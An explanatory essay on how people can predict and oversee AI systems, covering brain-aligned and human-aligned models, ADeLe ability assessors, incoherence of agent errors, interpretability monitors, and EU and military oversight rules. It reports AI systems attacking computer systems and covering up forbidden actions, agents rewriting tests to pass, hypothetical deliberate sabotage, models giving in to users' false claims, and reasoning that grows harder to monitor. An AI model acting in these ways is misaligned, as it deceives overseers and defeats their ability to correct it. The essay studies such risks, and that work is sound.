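Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs to match the brain to have a command of language. A more modest explanation is that activity in the brain's language regions carries information about grammar and meaning, so removing whatever predicts this activity from a model will probably remove some of that information too. However, Oota and colleagues found that compression could remove linguistic information from a model and leave its match with the brain almost unchanged.

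The tests are also weak evidence of how the models would respond to a user. They used simple classifiers, trained on each model's internal activity, which can show what information a model contains but not how the model uses it. A brain-tuned model could represent grammar better and still make mistakes that no person would.

In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to 12 models that process both images and text, then had a simulated user insist on something false about the pictures. Models whose activity better predicted activity in people's early visual cortex gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.44. How well a model predicted activity in the visual cortex as a whole had no clear relationship with how often it gave in.

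This result is correlational, so some other difference between the 12 models may explain it. The strongest link was for pressure from users who falsely denied that something existed. It was the only statistically significant link among 30 combinations of brain region and type of pressure, and chance alone would produce one or two.

### Training on human judgments

Researchers can also skip the brain and train a network directly on how people judge things. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most image models pick the cat, because they give more weight to background color and texture. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, developed a method called AligNet to correct this. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see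 the world more like we do*, describe it in three steps:

1. The team trained a small add-on to a large image model, using millions of odd-one-out choices that people had made. These choices covered only a few thousand pictures, so retraining the whole model would have made it fit those pictures too closely and forget other skills.
2. This "teacher" then made millions of new odd-one-out choices on a million other pictures, with a probability for each option.
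3. The team fine-tuned other image models, the "students", until the distances between their representations gave similar probabilities.

The students' representations changed a great deal. In one of them, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colors or textures before training, and close to other animals afterward.

The team then tested the students on new sets of three pictures of very different kinds of things. Before the training, the students made the most common human choice 36% to 57% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. Afterward they made it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than people agreed with one another (62%). Their uncertainty also became more human-like, as its correlation with how long people took to decide rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

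The training also helped the models learn categories from a single example of each, improving their results in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy on photographs that image models often mislabel rose by up to 9.5 points.

AligNet comes closer than the other interventions to making a model easier to predict. When an AligNet model and a similar model without the human-like structure chose differently, every participant in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study agreed more with the AligNet model. People who expect a model to choose as they would should therefore be right more often about an AligNet model. The result on uncertainty might be even more useful to a supervisor, who could expect the model to be unsure about the same pictures as people. But both results concern judgments of similarity, which the student models were trained on, so they don't show whether people could predict which photographs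 a student model will mislabel.

Linsley and colleagues describe harmonization, a method that trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. It uses data from the online game in which players highlighted the parts that helped them recognize an object. During training, a program calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's decision and compares the result with the players' highlights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce both the labeling errors and the mismatch with the highlights. Without this training, even the network that best matched the players captured only about half of the variation in their highlights.

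Harmonized networks made decisions more like people's, and adversarial images affected them in a more human-like way. They also predicted activity in monkey IT better, although they were not trained on brain data. Image models therefore do not have to fit monkey neurons less well as they become more accurate.

The method could make failures easier to foresee because it targets what a network bases its decisions on. A network that detects a cow by its head, as a person would, rather than by the grass around it should fail mainly when the head is hard to see, which people can anticipate.

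Both methods change only what the networks learn from. The networks are still ordinary image models that learn by backpropagation, so their mechanism is no more like a brain's than before.

### Do people predict the altered models better?

These experiments measured how well the altered model resisted attacks, how closely it resembled a brain or a person, or how well it did its task. None tested whether people could predict what the model would do. Dapello and colleagues suggested in 2020 that networks that behave more like people might have more intuitive biases, but they didn't test whether people find those biases intuitive.

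AligNet would suit such a test because each model exists both with and without the training. Researchers could show people some of a model's right and wrong answers, then ask them to predict its answers on new kinds of pictures. Both versions would need to be equally accurate on the pictures chosen. Otherwise, people who just assume the model will be right would seem to understand the more accurate version better.

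### Large differences between models that nobody based on the brain

A model's failures can also become easier to handle for reasons unrelated to brains. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often language models guess when they don't know a fact. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In October and November 2026, the firm measured hallucination rates from 4% to 59% in different models.

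Suppose two models each fail to answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 12 of the 300 (4%) and declines the other 288, so users know about nearly all its failures. The second gives wrong answers to 177 (59%), and users have to find them among 700 right ones.

Nobody designed any of these models to imitate a brain, so brain-likeness is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Differences in training, such as whether it rewards a model for answering "I don't know", are a more plausible explanation. But a low rate isn't always a good sign, because a model can also lower it by declining questions it could have answered.

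## Can AI behavior be predicted by measurement where intuition fails?

If we know that a model guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer, we can expect it to keep guessing on similar questions, even if we don't know how it works inside. Insurers forecast car accidents in much the same way. Such forecasts require enough past results and some reason to think new cases will be like the old ones, but the system doesn't have to resemble a person.

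### Scaling laws

Developers can forecast a language model's average performance in pre-training before they build it. They measure this by the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower is better. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, summarize the usual pattern, known as a scaling law:

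loss ∝ 1/*N*ᵅ,

where *N* is the number of weights and α is a constant that developers estimate from smaller models. If α is 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights has a loss about 21% lower. Loss also falls in a regular way with more training text and more computing power.

But average loss predicts particular abilities poorly. Multiplication makes up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model could learn to multiply with little change in its average loss. Smooth improvement can also produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the task rises from 12% to 82%. Specific actions, such as an agent deleting a database, are even harder to predict from loss because they also depend on training after pre-training.

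Average test scores have a similar weakness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test. A forecaster who gave the model a 79.8% chance of solving each problem would be right on average, but the forecasts would have an AUROC of 0.5 because they wouldn't distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

### ADeLe: rating what a task demands

Forecasting individual answers requires information about the question as well as the model. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *Nature* published the work in 2026.

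ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics that each rate one demand a question makes, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover things that can make a question harder without requiring more ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorized a common one. The other is how long the work takes, since ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one but don't require better arithmetic. A separate rating gives the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

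GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

The team then ran each model on the rated questions and plotted its success rate against the level of each demand, counting only questions on which no other demand had a higher level. A model's ability for each demand is the level at which its success rate crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half the questions at that level right and more of the easier ones.

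Unlike an average score, a model's ability score hardly depends on how difficult the test is. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If someone repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile, which already allows rough forecasts. For example, a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in natural science will probably fail a question that demands level 1 reasoning and level 4 science. The profile also shows the likely reason, which is that the model's science ability is too low for the question.

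To make more exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 models. It uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of simple tests, such as whether a question demands more than level 3 reasoning. Training an assessor took four seconds on an ordinary processor. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned a small Llama model to predict success from the question's text, which took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

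| Questions to forecast | AUROC, ADeLe | AUROC, fine-tuned Llama | Calibration error, ADeLe | Calibration error, fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

*Averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. A calibration error of 0.04 means that stated probabilities differ from actual success rates by four percentage points on average.*

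On familiar tasks, ADeLe was no better than the fine-tuned Llama at telling right answers from wrong ones, though its probabilities were more accurate. Its advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. A third assessor, which used a numerical summary of the words in each question, scored 0.81 on familiar tasks but 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. It had probably learned which topics a model did well on in the training questions, and those patterns didn't carry over, whereas a demand for level 4 reasoning means much the same thing in a chemistry test as in a law exam.

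ADeLe's rubrics draw on human psychology, and people can understand them. But the method measures where each model's success rate drops, without assuming that the model meets a demand the way a person would or that questions people find hard are also hard for the model. This is an advantage over human forecasters, who tend to rely on a single scale of difficulty and to assume that a model strong in one ability is strong in others. The size of the advantage is unknown, because the study compared ADeLe with other programs and not with people.

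### Where ADeLe's forecasts weaken

AUROC fell most on new benchmarks for models that reason at length before answering. It fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks had too few very hard questions to show where the stronger models fail. o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly. If so, the problem will be worse for the models of late 2026, unless testers keep adding harder questions and extending the scales.

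The o1 results also show why good calibration isn't enough to help users find wrong answers. On new benchmarks, the assessor's calibration error for o1 was below 0.02, which is excellent. But when a model is usually right, a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving nearly every question a high probability of a correct answer.

ADeLe so far covers text questions with answers that a program can grade, not an agent working for hours on a company's computers. It also measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. An agent may be able to ask permission before deleting a file and still not ask. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure such tendencies, and uses ADeLe's ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model begins its answer. In principle, an assessor could predict any outcome that testers can record often enough, including whether an agent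 asks permission.

### Rare behavior

Some outcomes are so rare that tests may miss them. An agent that deletes a database once in ten thousand jobs has a 90% chance of completing a thousand tests without deleting one. If that happens, an assessor trained on those tests would have no deletions to learn from.

Testers can estimate the probability of a rare event with fewer runs by breaking it into steps. Suppose the agent deletes the database only after three steps. It decides to free up disk space in one job in 100, then chooses the database folder in one of every 50 such cases, and then skips the backup half the time. Multiplied together, these rates mean it deletes the database in one job in 10,000. The testers can restart the agent many times from the point where it has just decided to free up space, so they may need only a few thousand runs instead of tens of thousands. This method works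 only for routes to the failure that somebody has thought of.

Testers can also calculate how likely a language model is to write a particular harmful command without waiting for it to do so, if they have access to the probabilities it gives each possible next token. If the command has five tokens and each has a probability of 0.05 given the ones before it, the model will write it about once in 3.2 million runs. The true risk may be higher, since other commands can do the same damage. If the model reasons before it acts, its chance of writing the command depends on that reasoning, so testers have to average over many samples of the reasoning.

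The risk also differs from request to request, and a few unusual requests may account for most of it. Testers can measure how the highest probability grows as they try more requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of leading to the deletion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If each tenfold increase in requests continues to raise the maximum tenfold, the riskiest of a million requests will have a one in 100 chance.

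That forecast goes far beyond the data, and it assumes that the trend continues and that users' requests resemble those in the test. A company that gives its agent a new tool, or a user who is trying to cause harm, breaks the second assumption. Measurement can therefore help predict rarer cases of the kind already sampled, but new kinds of case remain a problem.

### Can models predict themselves?

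Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than measuring its behavior. People can often say something useful about their own habits, and a model might have information about itself that outsiders lack.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Nine tests measured how often each model did things such as discriminate, lie under pressure or break the rules of its task. One of them measured, for each school or university subject, how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. Blandfort and Pawar then asked for predictions of these rates and calculated their correlation with the real ones.

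| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
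| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models given only a bare description could predict almost nothing useful about their own behavior. Providing the exact test items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general. The models seem to predict their own behavior from a general idea of how AI assistants behave, much as people rely on a general idea of how people behave. A separate model given a model's past results predicted that model's behavior better (0.28) than the model itself did.

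These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing particular to know about any of them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's behavior is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56. It was about 0.04 on a test of plain ability, where models mostly found the same subjects hard, but up to 0.97 on tests of agents that have to follow a policy. So there was plenty for models to know about themselves, at least on some tests, and they mostly didn't know it.

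Models did answer differently about themselves in one way, giving rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The leading models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior helped it describe the recorded behavior, but also changed that behavior, so the model partly learned to describe how it had acted before the fine-tuning.

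The most accurate predictions came from measuring other models, so forecasters can learn something about a new model before testing it. But this method works worst where models differ most. On one of the two policy tests for agents, the correlation with other models' behavior was −0.09. Measuring the model itself in similar situations isn't a reliable substitute. When the researchers had a program write new scenarios from a description of each test, the model's behavior in them correlated at only 0.14 with its behavior in the test. The exception was a test of whether agents act against their developers' intentions, where the correlation was 0.56.

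A model's statements can still be useful. The probability a model assigns to its current answer being right can be informative, as Steyvers and colleagues found when they compared these internal probabilities with users' estimates. Estimating that probability is a different task from describing how the model generally behaves.

### Randomness and incoherence

Even with perfect knowledge of a model, nobody could predict the outcome of a random draw. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of models' error comes from such variation. They divide a model's error into two parts:

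error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between repeated runs of the same task. Incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose an agent always completes one of its four tasks and completes each of the others on 60% of runs. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result on each of the three unreliable tasks is 0.6. That is 0.4 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. For the reliable task, both are zero. Averaged over the four tasks, the squared bias is 0.12 and the variance is 0.18, so the error is 0.30 and the incoherence is 0.18/0.30, or 0.6.

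In pass-or-fail cases like this one, the variance is also the best Brier score that any forecaster can expect. Someone who knew the agent's exact success rate on every task would score 0.18. Neither an assessor nor an inspection of the agent's internals could improve on that without information about the particular run. That person's AUROC would be only 0.68, because all three unreliable tasks get the same forecast and the agent sometimes succeeds on them. An assessor's AUROC of 0.75 could therefore mean that the assessor is poor or that the model is rather random.

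Randomness is less of a problem for predicting totals. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads. A company that runs an agent on thousands of small jobs can plan for its failures even if it can't predict which jobs will fail. This doesn't help when a single failure can do irreparable damage.

### The hot mess result

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. The pattern also appeared among runs of the same question, so it can't be only because hard questions take longer. Runs with more reasoning than usual had more incoherent errors than runs with less, though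 the two groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these transformers got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

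Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are likely to look like industrial accidents and less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, asking how the system could best achieve its goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, would predict few of these failures.

This conclusion should be treated with caution because incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. For example, one model might have a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, while a better model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. The better model has less than a third of the variance, but its incoherence is 0.75, compared with 0.33 for the other model.

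The measure also doesn't distinguish accidents from rare deliberate acts. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one job in a thousand, chosen at random, would have an incoherence of 0.999 on a pass-or-fail test, since it usually does the job properly. High incoherence therefore doesn't rule out a harmful goal. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Even if cover-ups are rare, they look more like attempts to achieve a goal than accidents.

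The tasks also had clear right answers, which training already rewards. Hägele and colleagues would expect steady bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Rewarding the wrong thing was also the problem with Wade's beetles, and it underlies many worries about reinforcement learning.

Long reasoning may accompany incoherence without causing it. When the team told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for all but Claude Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that can't find a good approach on a particular run both reasons for longer and reaches an arbitrary result. Either way, a run that is taking unusually long for its kind of task deserves a closer look from a supervisor.

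Averaging several answers reduces the variance without affecting the bias. Averaging nine independent answers would reduce a variance of 0.18 to 0.02. With a squared bias of 0.12, incoherence would then fall from 0.6 to 0.14, and most of the remaining error would be bias, which is predictable. The team confirmed the effect with o4-mini on science questions. But averaging doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

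### One belief behind many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Smolin and Wilder asked whether an observer can predict a model's decisions by assuming that the model holds a single degree of belief.

The study used 1,500 cases of three kinds: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. A model was given 16 separate requests about each case. Some were for a probability, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and others were for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Many of the decisions came in three versions that should have the same answer. The model might be told to order the test if the chance of disease is above one in three, told that missing a case is twice as bad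 as a needless test, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not.

They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number for each case, the belief *z*. In the version that applies to new kinds of request, the probability *P* that a model orders the test follows

logit(*P*) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)],

where *t* is the threshold in the instructions, α is a general leaning toward or against acting, and β is how closely the model's actions follow its belief. Take a threshold of one in three and no general leaning. If β is 4, a model with a belief of 50% orders the test 94% of the time, and one with a belief of 25% does so 17% of the time. If β is 1, the figures are 67% and 40%, so the belief is much less useful for predicting the action.

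Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief, a single number, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, they ranked 80% to 95% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions remained accurate for versions of the question and kinds of case that they hadn't used to fit the formula. Less capable models were harder to predict, and some needed a higher chance of disease to take the bet than to order the test in the other two versions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined for this difference, largely treated the three versions alike.

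Asking a model for a probability predicted its decisions nearly as well as inferring its belief from all its other answers. For the best models, that one reply gave over 90% of the predictive power. So a supervisor who wants to predict a capable model's decision about a patient can learn a lot by asking it for the probability of the disease, though asking about its general habits would help little.

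This kind of prediction is familiar, since people also predict each other from beliefs. It doesn't show that the models have beliefs in the human sense, that they form them as people do, or that the beliefs are accurate. A model can act consistently, and therefore predictably, on a mistaken estimate.

### How both results can hold

Part of the answer is that the studies count different things. Smolin and Wilder looked at all of a model's answers, including the many cases where the patient was clearly healthy or clearly at risk, while incoherence concerns only errors. A capable model may give the same answer every time in most cases but vary on a few borderline ones. Its behavior would then fit a single belief very well, even though most of its remaining errors would come from that variation.

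The tasks also differ in length. Ordering a test is one decision, while fixing a bug takes dozens of actions, and a small early difference can change the rest of the run.

Another experiment by Smolin and Wilder suggests how a model can be consistent within a run but inconsistent between runs. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times without stating a probability. They then asked for a probability several separate times, each time continuing from the end of one of those pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike. The reasoning an answer followed explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case, and it usually helped predict the model's decisions too.

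Suppose a model reads the same patient's record on Monday and on Tuesday. On Monday its reasoning focuses on the patient's age and it estimates a probability of 45%, so it orders the test and would also take the bet. On Tuesday its reasoning focuses on a normal blood pressure reading and it estimates 20%, so it does neither. The decisions are consistent within each day, but whether the patient gets the test depends on the day. An observer who has read the reasoning can predict the decision much better than one who has read only the record.

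This explanation is plausible but untested on the tasks where Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence. GPT-5.6 Terra is also much newer than Claude Sonnet 4 or o3-mini. Researchers could test the explanation by running a current model many times on long programming tasks, asking it at intervals what is causing the bug, and checking whether its later actions follow from its latest answer.

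### Prediction from internal mechanisms

All the methods described so far use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they depend on new cases resembling old ones. An account of the model's internal mechanism could in principle make it possible to predict behavior in cases unlike the old ones. Interpretability research tries to provide such an account by studying the activity inside a network.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how these produce behavior. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text that people can read is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable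 enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

One tool of this kind is the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce, and uses this to list the concepts that the activity represents. If someone asks a model for the currency of the country whose capital is Nairobi, a good lens should show "Kenya" in the middle layers, even though the model writes only "shilling". The lens averages over many positions in many texts, some of which add mostly noise. Writing in *Circuits Updates* in October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a version that sorts the activity into groups, fits a separate lens to each and largely discards the groups that give poor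 readings. This version found such intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they present this as an early result.

Reading a model's activity gives a different kind of forecast from ADeLe's. A supervisor may be able to use it to see that an agent is about to do something it shouldn't, but a buyer can't use it to predict how the agent will behave next month. Reading activity matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. With such models, an observer who relied on the written reasoning to predict a decision, as in the example of the two days, would have less information.

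Some researchers think a full account is possible. Many gave up on studying individual units because some units responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret.

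Engineers made those improvements to help deep networks learn, not to imitate brains or to make the networks easier to interpret. If the result holds more widely, today's networks are closer to the clean designs in Bostrom's argument than they appear. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each unit responds to is still not enough to know what the units will do together. Thompson's team could examine each of the 32 working cells in his circuit but never found out how the circuit kept time.

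## How much prediction does human oversight need?

Oversight of an AI system means people's ability to authorize, monitor, correct and stop it. How much prediction this takes depends on what the overseer has to decide. Someone deciding whether to leave Thompson's circuit running, for example, would need to know only that every wave reset it, not how it kept time.

### Actions, outcomes, limits and timing

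Suppose a company has a coding agent update its billing software overnight. A manager who approves every command sees each one before it runs, so she has to predict what it will do but not which commands the agent will choose. What a command does depends on the company's computers as much as on the agent. At 400 commands a night and 30 seconds per command, she would be reading for more than three hours, and she would probably read less carefully toward the end.

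If she checks only the result, she needs to know how likely billing is to work in the morning. An assessor or the agent's record on similar jobs can provide an estimate without anyone predicting which lines of code the agent will change.

She may care most about limits, for example that the agent never touches customers' payment details. She can enforce this limit by giving the agent an account with no access to those details, which doesn't require predicting its behavior. She then relies on the access controls, which are ordinary software that engineers wrote and can test. But somebody has to think of each limit beforehand, and a capable agent may look for a way around it. Lindsey reports that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

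The engineer on call needs to know when to step in. If the agent runs two commands a second and the engineer takes five minutes to understand an alarm, 600 commands will run in the meantime. The alarm therefore has to come well before the damage, unless the agent pauses when the alarm sounds or the company can undo its actions.

Familiarity with human minds would probably help overseers most in deciding when to intervene. In Kandul and colleagues' spaceship game, participants recognized a person's failed landings more often than the network's. Guessing how a landing would end was much like deciding whether to take over. Familiarity matters less for access restrictions, because withholding a database password keeps an agent out whether or not it thinks like a person.

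### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences) gives the best-known argument that one can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to judge from their moves who is better, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either. But he believes Kasparov is the better player, and so predicts that Kasparov will win.

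Suppose an amateur looks at a chess position and thinks Kasparov is equally likely to play any of three moves. If Kasparov chose among the three by rolling a die, the amateur's forecast for that move would be the same. But someone who chose every move that way would soon lose. The amateur expects Kasparov to win because Kasparov chooses for reasons the amateur can't see.

A comment under *Belief in Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong explains that predicting a win for Kasparov requires knowing that he is trying to win, as well as knowing the chance of each move. By contrast, someone who knows the chance of each bounce in a pinball machine knows everything about the machine, including that the ball will end up at the bottom.

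Suppose Kasparov has promised to lose to a friend's child. An amateur who doesn't know this may guess his early moves about as well as usual, but will be wrong about the result. Nobody worries about this at a tournament, because the game sets the goal of winning. Its rules also limit how Kasparov can pursue that goal, so he can't secretly remove his opponent's queen.

An AI agent's goal is harder to know than Kasparov's in a chess game. A developer who tells a skilled agent to make failing tests pass can expect them to pass, but the agent might fix the bug or rewrite the tests. If training rewarded passing tests, the agent may count either as success. Greater skill makes the outcome more predictable only in the respects that the agent's real goal covers. The agent may sacrifice anything else the developer cares about to reach that goal.

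If the agent's goal conflicts with the overseer's, the argument implies that a much stronger agent will probably get its way. It doesn't show how, so the overseer can't prepare a defense against each move. This is a reason to settle the agent's goal and limits before giving it any power, rather than count on catching it later.

The argument also assumes that the agent reliably plays well. Hägele and colleagues found that errors on long tasks vary greatly between runs. A player who forgets which side they are on in one game out of ten can't be relied on to win, even if they play the other nine brilliantly. For current agents, a measured success rate therefore predicts outcomes better than a general belief in their intelligence.

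### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require anyone to predict an AI system's individual actions. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements are meant to ensure that when the system surprises its overseers, they notice and can act.

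Companies don't have to comply yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. So it is too early to know how regulators will judge whether an overseer understands a system well enough.

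It is also unclear what kind of understanding helps. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Drivers who understood how the system worked were better at overriding its unsafe behavior than drivers who only knew how to use the controls. But in their own study of a writing assistant, people who learned how it worked tended to accept more of its flawed suggestions. A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned how the assistant worked, compared with 22% of those accepted by the rest. A company therefore can't assume that showing its staff a video about how language models work makes them competent overseers.

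### What military rules require

People debating weapons have for years distinguished between predicting a system's actions and predicting its performance. Arthur Holland Michel's report *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates two meanings of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs consistently with its past performance. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission.

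His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if it has performed very reliably in every test, the people who launch it can't know which way it will turn, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Any autonomous system has some operational unpredictability, because people use such systems for situations they can't foresee. This unpredictability grows with longer missions and more complicated surroundings.

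Michel treats understandability as separate from predictability and says it depends on the person as well as the machine. An engineer with a week to study a system's records may understand a decision that a soldier with ten seconds can't. How much predictability and understanding a military needs depends on the task and the consequences of failure. It can tolerate more surprising turns from a drone that only maps tunnels than from one that carries explosives.

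The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so nobody can approve each shot.

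The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists further requirements, including rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests and, with some exceptions, approval by senior officials before formal development starts. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. A commander thus needs to know the weapon's limits and test record, but not which target it will attack.

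The word "appropriate" is vague. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's 2026 defense bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but doesn't explain what would count as appropriate. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Being in the loop usually means approving each attack, which is more than the directive requires.

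Even if a person approves every attack, they may lack the time or information to catch mistakes. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each attack. Early in that war, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Without newer information about the building, even a reviewer who could perfectly predict the targeting software would have approved that strike.

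CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right because it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The Pentagon has an opportunity to do so because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. But Tan (2026), in Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported that the government had not published a new version by late September.

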